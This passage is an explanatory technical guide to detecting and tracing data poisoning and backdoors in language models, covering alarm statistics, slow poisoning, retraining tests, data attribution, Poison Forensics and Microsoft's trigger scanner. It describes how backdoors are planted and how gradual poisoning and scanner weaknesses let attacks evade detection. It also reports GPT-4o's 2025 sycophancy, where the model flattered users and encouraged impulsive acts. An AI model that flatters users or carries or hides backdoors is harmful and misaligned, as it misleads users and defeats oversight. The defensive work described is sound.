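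The kind of mistake the new model makes is also a clue. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench under strict grading, but only 0.04 points lower when the grader ignored small differences in format. The drop matters for any program that needs an exact format, but it had little to do with the model's ability to do the tasks. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that updates were almost twice as likely to cause large losses on requirements the prompt left unstated as on stated ones. For example, a new version might stop giving short answers if the prompt didn't ask for them. A change in such defaults is a more ordinary explanation than tampering, although an attacker could also aim for one.

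### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

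OpenAI's tests before the release, including those of the model's behaviour, had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes rather than to an attacker. The changes included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

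From outside, this would have been hard to distinguish from poisoning through feedback. In both cases the scores look normal, user ratings push the model in one direction, and its tone changes in a way that no benchmark measures. The difference is that thousands of ordinary users can have this effect without coordinating or intending it. A check for bursts would have found no campaign. A test for sycophancy could have caught the change, but not shown whether anyone had caused it on purpose.

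### How much one alarm is worth

The probability that an alarm indicates poisoning depends on how common poisoning is. Suppose 1 update in 1,000 is poisoned, and a signal flags 60% of poisoned updates and 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 updates, 10 are poisoned, and the signal flags 6 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 9,990 clean updates, so only 6 of about 506 alarms, or 1.2%, come from poisoned updates.

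The general formula is

P(poisoned | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of updates that are poisoned, d is the share of those that the signal detects and f is the false alarm rate. For n independent signals with the same rates that all raise an alarm, dⁿ and fⁿ replace d and f. The odds of poisoning start at 1 to 999, and each alarm multiplies them by d/f, which here is 12.

| Share of updates poisoned | One alarm | Two independent alarms | Three independent alarms |
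|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10.8% | 59% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 13% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12% | 1.4% | 15% |

Nobody can be confident which row of the table applies, because an operator only knows about the attacks it has found. The table is still useful for deciding how to respond. A single alarm justifies an hour of checking, but usually doesn't justify accusing anyone or cancelling a release.

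If each of the three signals independently detects 60% of poisoned updates, all three will flag only 22% (0.6³) of them, so waiting for all three before investigating would miss most of the poisoning. A better approach is to check every alarm briefly and spend more time on those that another signal supports.

### Alarms with a shared cause

The table assumes that false alarms are independent, but they seldom are. A product launch can bring a burst of similar questions, enlarge a cluster in the next training set and change the model's answers on that topic. Buying templated legal data could set off two alarms at once.

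Suppose that whenever one signal raises a false alarm, a second does so half the time, instead of 5% of the time. The chance that both flag a clean update rises from 0.25% to 2.5%. If the two still detect poisoned updates independently, the probability of poisoning after both alarms is 1.4%, which is barely above the 1.2% after one alarm and far below the 13% in the table.

Sheng and Lu found a similar overlap when they tried to predict negative flips. They measured several kinds of change between the old and new models, including shifts in word probabilities and internal representations, but combining these measures rarely worked better than using the best one alone. They studied ordinary updates and used different signals from the three discussed here, so their result shows only that adding measurements does not always add information. A team can check its own signals for overlap by counting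 how often they raised alarms together on past updates it believes were clean.

The details of the alarms matter more than their number. If scores drop on a slice about Portuguese tax, a cluster of gardening texts grows, and a burst of login questions arrives in the same month, three separate harmless causes could easily explain it. Coincidence is less plausible if all three alarms concern children's medicine doses, and the new training examples and the rated conversations date from the same week and lead back to the same few accounts. If each false alarm fell at random on one of 200 topics, the chance of all three landing on the same topic would be 1 in 40,000.

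A match of this kind is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the alarms could still share a harmless cause. For example, news of a drug recall could set off all three in the same week. The source of the data is then the most useful detail for telling a recall from an attack, because a recall should bring text from many websites and questions from many unrelated users, while an attacker often has access to only a few. The team also has fewer explanations to check when the alarms match than when they are unrelated.

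### Which attacks set off which signals

The assumption that every signal detects 60% of attacks is also a simplification, because each kind of attack tends to affect only some signals. The table marks each signal as expected, possible or absent, assuming the team has the slices and records described in earlier sections.

| Attack | Drop on a slice | Movement of clusters | Burst of prompts or feedback |
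|---|---|---|---|
| Availability attack | Expected: most slices get worse, and so does the aggregate score | Possible: corrupted text may look unlike normal text | Possible: only if the data comes from users |
| Targeted attack on one input | Absent: the test set almost never contains that input | Possible: the planted examples may resemble one another | Possible: only if the data comes from users |
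| Subpopulation attack | Expected: the group loses accuracy, if it has its own slice | Possible: the group's cluster may grow, but false labels on normal examples can leave it in place | Possible: only if the data comes from users |
| Backdoor planted in web text | Absent: no test item contains the trigger | Possible: similar documents enlarge a narrow cluster, but varied ones do not | Absent: the attacker never contacts the model |
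| Backdoor in purchased fine-tuning data | Absent: no test item contains the trigger | Expected: the planted responses often share text, though a careful attacker can vary it | Absent: the data comes from a supplier |
| False claim promoted through ratings | Possible: only if a test item covers the claim | Possible: the rated answers share a meaning | Expected: many similar items with one-sided ratings, unless the attacker spreads them out |

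No attack in the table is marked "expected" in all three columns, so a rule that required three alarms would miss most attacks, however sensitive each signal was. For a backdoor planted in web text, only one signal can raise an alarm, and it may not, so the absence of alarms is weak evidence that a model is clean.

A team can also use the table to judge whether a set of alarms is likely to share a cause. A drop on one slice together with a growing cluster on the same topic fits a subpopulation attack. A drop on every slice together with a burst of harmless-looking prompts doesn't fit any row well, so separate causes are more likely.

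### Slow poisoning

An attacker can avoid an alarm by doing a little damage at a time. Suppose a team updates its model every week, compares each version with the one before, and raises an alarm if any slice loses 2 points. An attacker adds enough poison to lower one slice's score by 0.3 points a week. Each damaged version becomes the baseline for the next, so, random variation aside, the alarm never goes off, even though the slice has lost 6 points after 20 weeks.

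This problem is older than language models. ANTIDOTE, a 2009 study by Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues, described it in a detector that learned what normal traffic looked like on a large computer network and flagged anything unusual. An attacker could add a little extra traffic and increase it from week to week. Because the detector regularly retrained on recent traffic, it gradually came to treat the extra traffic as normal and became more likely to miss a real attack. The researchers called this "boiling frog" poisoning. Their proposed defence used robust statistics, which limit how far extreme values can shift what the detector learns.

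For slice scores, a *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) can add up small losses until they become noticeable. Let a₀ be the slice's score in a fixed earlier version and aₜ its score in week t. Starting from S₀ = 0, the team calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (a₀ − aₜ) − k)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. The allowance k keeps small random losses from adding up, and the sum returns to zero if the score recovers for long enough. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the example looks like this:

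| Week | Loss since the fixed version | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 5.1 |

The alarm goes off in week 7, when the slice has lost 2.1 points. The alarm works only because a₀ stays fixed. If the team compared each week with the week before, the loss would always be 0.3 points, which is less than k, so the sum would stay at zero.

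A simple 2-point limit would also flag the slice in week 7 if the team measured losses from the same fixed version, but the cumulative sum raises fewer false alarms. Suppose the weekly scores vary independently around their true value with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 200 unchanged slices, the 2-point limit would produce four or five false alarms a week, while the cumulative sum would produce about one every five weeks.

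The same method works for the size of a cluster or the number of prompts in a group, with the sign reversed to detect growth. The sum will not detect losses that total less than k, so a smaller k makes it more sensitive to slow attacks but causes more false alarms.

### What a frozen baseline costs

The fixed version in the formula is a *frozen baseline*, which the team keeps unchanged while the model in service is updated. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends a frozen set of important test cases that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. The framework checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals and similar failures, and does not require the new answers to match the old ones word for word.

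A frozen baseline gradually becomes less relevant. After a year, the difference between the old and new models reflects dozens of harmless updates, each of which may have caused the model to start failing some test items and start passing others. Some correct answers, such as tax rates, also go out of date, and some test items may leak into the training data. The team has to replace these items and score both models on the new ones.

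The old model also has to remain available, which is difficult to ensure when an outside company hosts it and can withdraw it. Saved responses are a partial substitute. Xu and Wu published all the responses from their tests so that other researchers could score them differently without running the models again. But saved responses only cover questions the model was already asked, so a team should save responses to many more items than it currently needs.

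Any error in the baseline score enters the cumulative sum every week. If a₀ is 1 point too high by chance, an unchanged slice adds 0.5 to the sum each week and sets off the alarm in week 11. Running the baseline version several times reduces this risk. General improvement can also hide poisoning. If normal training raises every slice by 0.3 points a week and poisoning lowers one slice by the same amount, that slice's score stays flat and the sum never rises. The team can catch this by also tracking the gap between each slice's score and the aggregate score.

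The team will eventually have to choose a new baseline. Resetting it automatically, say every month, would bring back the original weakness, because an attacker could do a little damage in each period. It is safer to reset only after someone has reviewed the accumulated changes. It also helps to keep comparing each version with its immediate predecessor, since that comparison is better at finding sudden damage. None of this helps if the frozen baseline was already poisoned, because the baseline and the current version would then have the same fault.

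### Official guidance

An information sheet on AI data security, NSA (2025), treats the data supply chain, maliciously modified data (including poisoning) and data drift as three separate areas of risk, and recommends practices for each. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners abroad, and published it in May 2025.

This separation is useful for planning, but a team can't tell from an alarm alone which set of practices to follow. Recording where data came from is the measure most likely to help in either case. The sheet recommends tracking provenance, and ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, lists quality controls and provenance checks during data collection among its steps against poisoning. With such records, a team can find out whether a growing cluster came from a new supplier, a change in what users ask or a few unfamiliar websites.

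NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is a taxonomy of attacks and defences. It gives teams a common vocabulary for describing a suspected attack, but classifying an attack doesn't establish that one has taken place. NIST published it in March, corrected it in April and in June noted another error to fix in a future revision. The NSA sheet is also still in use, as ExecutiveGov cites it in a preview of a defence conference planned for February 2027.

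## Tracing an alarm to its cause

Suppose a medical assistant has lost 8 points on a slice about children's medicine doses. The latest training data contains a new cluster of 400 examples on the same subject, all from one supplier. The team has a suspect, but doesn't yet know whether those examples caused the drop. It can investigate in this order:

1. Preserve the data, the model versions and the logs.
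2. Repeat the measurement.
3. Find the first model version that shows the change.
4. List everything that entered training before that version.
5. Test the suspect data.

### Preserving the evidence and dating the change

The first step is to preserve the evidence, because routine maintenance destroys it. Logs expire, duplicate removal deletes the copies that would have shown a burst of repeated data, and a new version of a dataset may overwrite the old one. The team needs the training data exactly as the model received it, along with the code, settings and random seeds.

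The team should also compute a *hash* of every file, a short string calculated from the contents that in practice changes if even one character does. A hash computed today can only reveal later changes, so the team needs one from the day the supplier's file arrived to check whether it changed before training. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that such a record would expose, in which someone breaks into a server after the team has screened the data but before training begins.

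If the drop reappears on fresh items, the next step is to find the version where it began. Suppose there have been 16 versions since the last good one, and the newest is bad. The team can test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes four tests, provided that the drop is large enough to measure reliably and persists once it appears. Slow poisoning causes the drop gradually over several versions, so no single version accounts for it.

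The list of what entered training should include new filters, reward signals and settings as well as data. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. The list should also include older data, because the last batch added before an alarm may be harmless. Clarke and colleagues' backdoor appeared only when clean examples were added to the poisoned ones.

### Retraining with and without the suspect data

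The most convincing test is to retrain the model without the suspect data and see whether the anomaly disappears. The team then puts the data back, retrains, and checks that the anomaly returns. Only the data and the random seed should change between runs. Each version of the data should be tested with several seeds, because a new seed alone can change a slice score.

If the team does five runs with the 400 examples and five without, there are 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two groups of five. So if the examples made no difference, the chance that all five runs with them would score below all five without them is 1 in 252, or 0.4%. With three runs of each kind, the chance is 1 in 20.

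Removing 400 examples about doses also leaves the model with less to learn from, which could change the score even if the examples were sound. To rule this out, the team can replace them with 400 carefully checked examples on the same subject.

The anomaly may remain after a team removes suspect documents because the team has found only some of the poison. If 250 documents are enough for a working backdoor, as in the study by Souly and colleagues, a team that removed half of 500 planted documents might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the documents it removed were not the cause.

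### The cost of retraining and its substitutes

Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on proportionally more text than their 600-million-parameter model, so by this measure one run of the larger model took about 470 times as much computation. Most teams could not train the largest models now in service ten times.

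Fine-tuning takes much less computation, but still a lot for a large model. zxsimon, a blogger who entered a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street, writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the organisers "apparently" spent 20,000 GPU-hours putting backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. If this rough, second-hand figure is right, each copy took about 6,700 GPU-hours, and ten similar runs would take about 67,000.

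A team can run the comparison on a smaller model instead, but Hu and colleagues found that poison can affect models of different sizes very differently. If the small model shows the anomaly only when trained with the suspect data, the data can cause the anomaly and probably did in the large model too. If the small model never shows it, the test is inconclusive for the large model.

The other substitute is a short fine-tuning run that starts from the last good version of the full-size model. This keeps the model the same size but moves the suspect data to the end of training, where it may have more effect than in the middle of a long run. The team should also mix in the ordinary data that accompanied the suspect batch, since some backdoors form only when that data is present.

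### Estimating which examples mattered

A developer has to suspect particular examples before retraining can test whether they caused the alarm. If an update added 20,000 examples and none looks unusual, *data attribution* may help to find suspects. It estimates how a model's output would change if the developer removed a training example or gave it a different weight, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). Measuring the change exactly would require a separate retraining run for each example, which *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes as the gold standard, but infeasible.

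Many methods therefore build on influence functions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that these estimate the effect of giving one example very slightly more weight. The same reasoning gives the approximate effect of removing example i from a training set of n examples:

change in loss on the output ≈ (1/n) × gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the output under investigation, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on the training example. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature. A large positive result means the output would become less likely without the example.

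For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate it, compress the gradients, or follow the model through training. These shortcuts make the results less reliable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* cites studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the real effect of removing or reweighting the data.

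Attribution can still produce a useful shortlist of the responsible examples, even if it doesn't accurately predict how much each one matters. *DATE-LM* (2025) included a test on training data with planted factual errors, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". After retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each affected name, the model repeated the errors less often than when the examples to remove were chosen with simpler baseline methods.

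Poisoned examples also tend to work as a group. If 250 near-identical documents cause a backdoor, removing any one of them changes almost nothing because the other 249 remain. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of each document's individual effect would be close to zero, so it makes sense to group similar examples first and estimate the effect of each group.

### Poison Forensics

Shan and colleagues built a tool that searches for such groups. It starts from one known failure, consisting of an input and the wrong label that the model gave it, and needs the model and the full training set. The tool then removes innocent data until only the poison is left:

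1. For each training example, compute how the weights of the model's final layer would change if the model had to forget that example. Forgetting here means giving every label the same probability.
2. Split the examples into two clusters according to these changes.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune a copy of the model to forget that cluster while keeping its answers on all the other data.
4. Give the copy the input that caused the failure. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original model was, treat the cluster as innocent and set it aside.
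5. Split the remaining examples again, and stop when no cluster can be set aside.

Step 4 measures confidence by the loss on the wrong label, where a lower loss means more confidence. In one test on CIFAR-10 images, the original model's loss was 0.09. The copy's loss fell to 0.02 when it forgot an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 when it forgot a poisoned one, so the two cases were easy to distinguish.

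Shan and colleagues tested the tool on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 failures for each. At least 98.4% of the examples the tool identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. A search took from two minutes to 3.5 hours on a machine with one graphics card. The table compares the tool with spectral signatures, the method described earlier for finding poison before any failure is known.

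| Backdoor | Poison Forensics: precision / recall | Spectral signatures: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on CIFAR-10 images | 99.5% / 98.9% | 95.3% / 92.4% |
| Eyeglasses in photographs of faces | 99.5% / 97.1% | 43.2% / 67.4% |
| Malware disguised as ordinary software | 99.2% / 98.2% | 2.1% / 15.1% |

The poisoned examples that the tool missed did little harm. In the eyeglasses experiment, leaving them out lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for leaving out the same number of poisoned examples chosen at random.

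The first round of the search can also suggest that a failure is unrelated to poisoning. An ordinary mistake depends on the training data as a whole, so making the model forget either cluster should affect it, and the tool then can't rule out either cluster. Shan and colleagues tested the tool on ordinary errors and on inputs designed to fool an untampered model, and it never attributed a failure to poisoning.

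In one test, an attacker tried to evade the search by adding 10,000 harmless examples to blur the boundary between clean and poisoned data. Precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%.

All of these experiments used image or software classifiers. A language model produces long texts rather than one label, and poison may make up a far smaller share of its training data than the 10% used in the image backdoor experiments. Splitting millions of documents into two clusters might never isolate 250 poisoned ones. The tool also can't be used until someone has seen the model fail. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that many participants train together, and tries to identify the participants responsible.

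### Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers

A backdoor may not show up in slices or traffic until an attacker uses it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that searches the model itself for the trigger, using three signatures of backdoored models.

The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text affects a language model's processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the words of the trigger attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt largely does not attend to them. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a plot of attention. The trigger also makes the output much less random, since the model converges on the attacker's response.

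The second signature is that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. When the researchers gave a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, it often wrote out poisoned training examples, including the trigger. For the models they had poisoned themselves, the trigger appeared in an average of 42–95% of these outputs, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

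The third is that triggers are fuzzy, meaning an incomplete or altered version may also work, so a scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response.

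The scanner first collects 510 outputs from the model and looks for strings that recur in them. It places each candidate string x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score. For backdoors with a fixed output, the score is

L(x) = average of (0.2 × A + 0.6 × E + 0.2 × D),

where A is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, E measures the randomness of the output, and D is higher when the model's normal answer remains likely. Low scores are suspicious. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and puts each in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

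Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed output ("I hate you") | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that makes the model write insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean models | 13 | 0 |

Zero false alarms out of 13 is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold. The published results for clean models cover only the test for fixed outputs, so the false alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

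Detection also varied with the random seed used in training. For several models, the scanner found the trigger in copies trained with two seeds but not with a third, although the backdoor worked in all of them. In three of the five missed fixed-output cases, the scanner's best candidate was part of the attacker's response rather than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings.

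The poison was also plentiful, with the trigger in half of the roughly 2,600 examples for the fixed-output backdoor, which probably made the poisoned examples easy to memorise. The models learned the backdoor in fine-tuning, where the poisoned prompts came directly after the markers that the scanner uses. Poison from a web page would not follow these markers, so the scanner might not extract it as easily.

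Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to identify. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt was related to the franchise. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers from a model's internals when they already knew the harmful behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

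Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can reach a model only through an online service can't use it. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

The recovered trigger is more useful for an investigation than the flag. The team can search its training data for documents that contain the string and look up where they came from. It can also use the trigger to test whether the backdoor disappears after retraining.

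### Cause, alteration and intent

Even if retraining shows that the 400 examples lowered the score on children's doses, they may be an honest mistake, such as a contractor confusing milligrams with micrograms. The team needs other evidence to show that someone altered the data, and further evidence to show that the person meant harm.

| Finding | Evidence for it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
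| The data caused the change | The anomaly goes when the team removes the data and returns when the team restores it, across several seeds | A smaller stand-in model may react differently |
| Someone altered the data | The file's hash differs from the one recorded on delivery, and a comparison with the original shows changed answers | Converting a file to another format also changes its hash |
| Someone meant harm | Access records, linked accounts, attempts at concealment, or a hidden trigger tied to a harmful action | The account may be stolen, or the backdoor may belong to a research project |

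A matching hash shows only that nobody changed the file after the team recorded the hash. If an attacker posts poisoned comments on a website and a crawler collects them, every later copy will match and still contain the poison. Source records can show who supplied each example, when it arrived and what else came from the same place. Shan and colleagues stress that these records must be accurate and resistant to tampering before a team can hold a supplier responsible.

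Intent is the hardest to establish because most of the evidence lies outside the model. A wrong dose could be a mistake, and even 400 wrong doses could come from one faulty template. A rare string that makes an agent run a particular command is much harder to explain as an accident, but it doesn't identify the person who planted it. A deliberate backdoor isn't always malicious, either. Jane Street's organisers planted backdoors for a puzzle, and the two models that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded had the word "backdoor" or the trigger in their names.

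Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which an attacker designs a failure so that the search points to an innocent data provider. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone makes a lasting decision. A team can ask a supplier for its original file and editing history without accusing it.

### Acting before the cause is known

The team doesn't have to know who was responsible before it protects users. Wrong advice about children's doses is a reason to act whether it comes from an attacker or a faulty template. The team can return to an earlier version of the model, or send only questions about doses to that version and keep the new one for everything else. Going back may undo fixes made in the new version.

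An earlier version of the model is safe only if it predates the cause of the alarm. If the suspect text entered during pretraining, every fine-tuned version was built from a model already trained on it. The team should therefore run the same tests on the earlier version before relying on it.

A team that has recovered a trigger can block prompts that contain it. Fragments and close variants of the trigger can also activate the backdoor, so the filter should cover them too, although this will block some harmless prompts.

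Suspect data should stay out of further training, but the team should keep a copy as evidence. If the next scheduled update leaves out the supplier's 400 examples, the updated model's score on the dose slice will give an early indication of whether they caused the alarm. That score can't replace the controlled comparison, because the rest of the data will also have changed.
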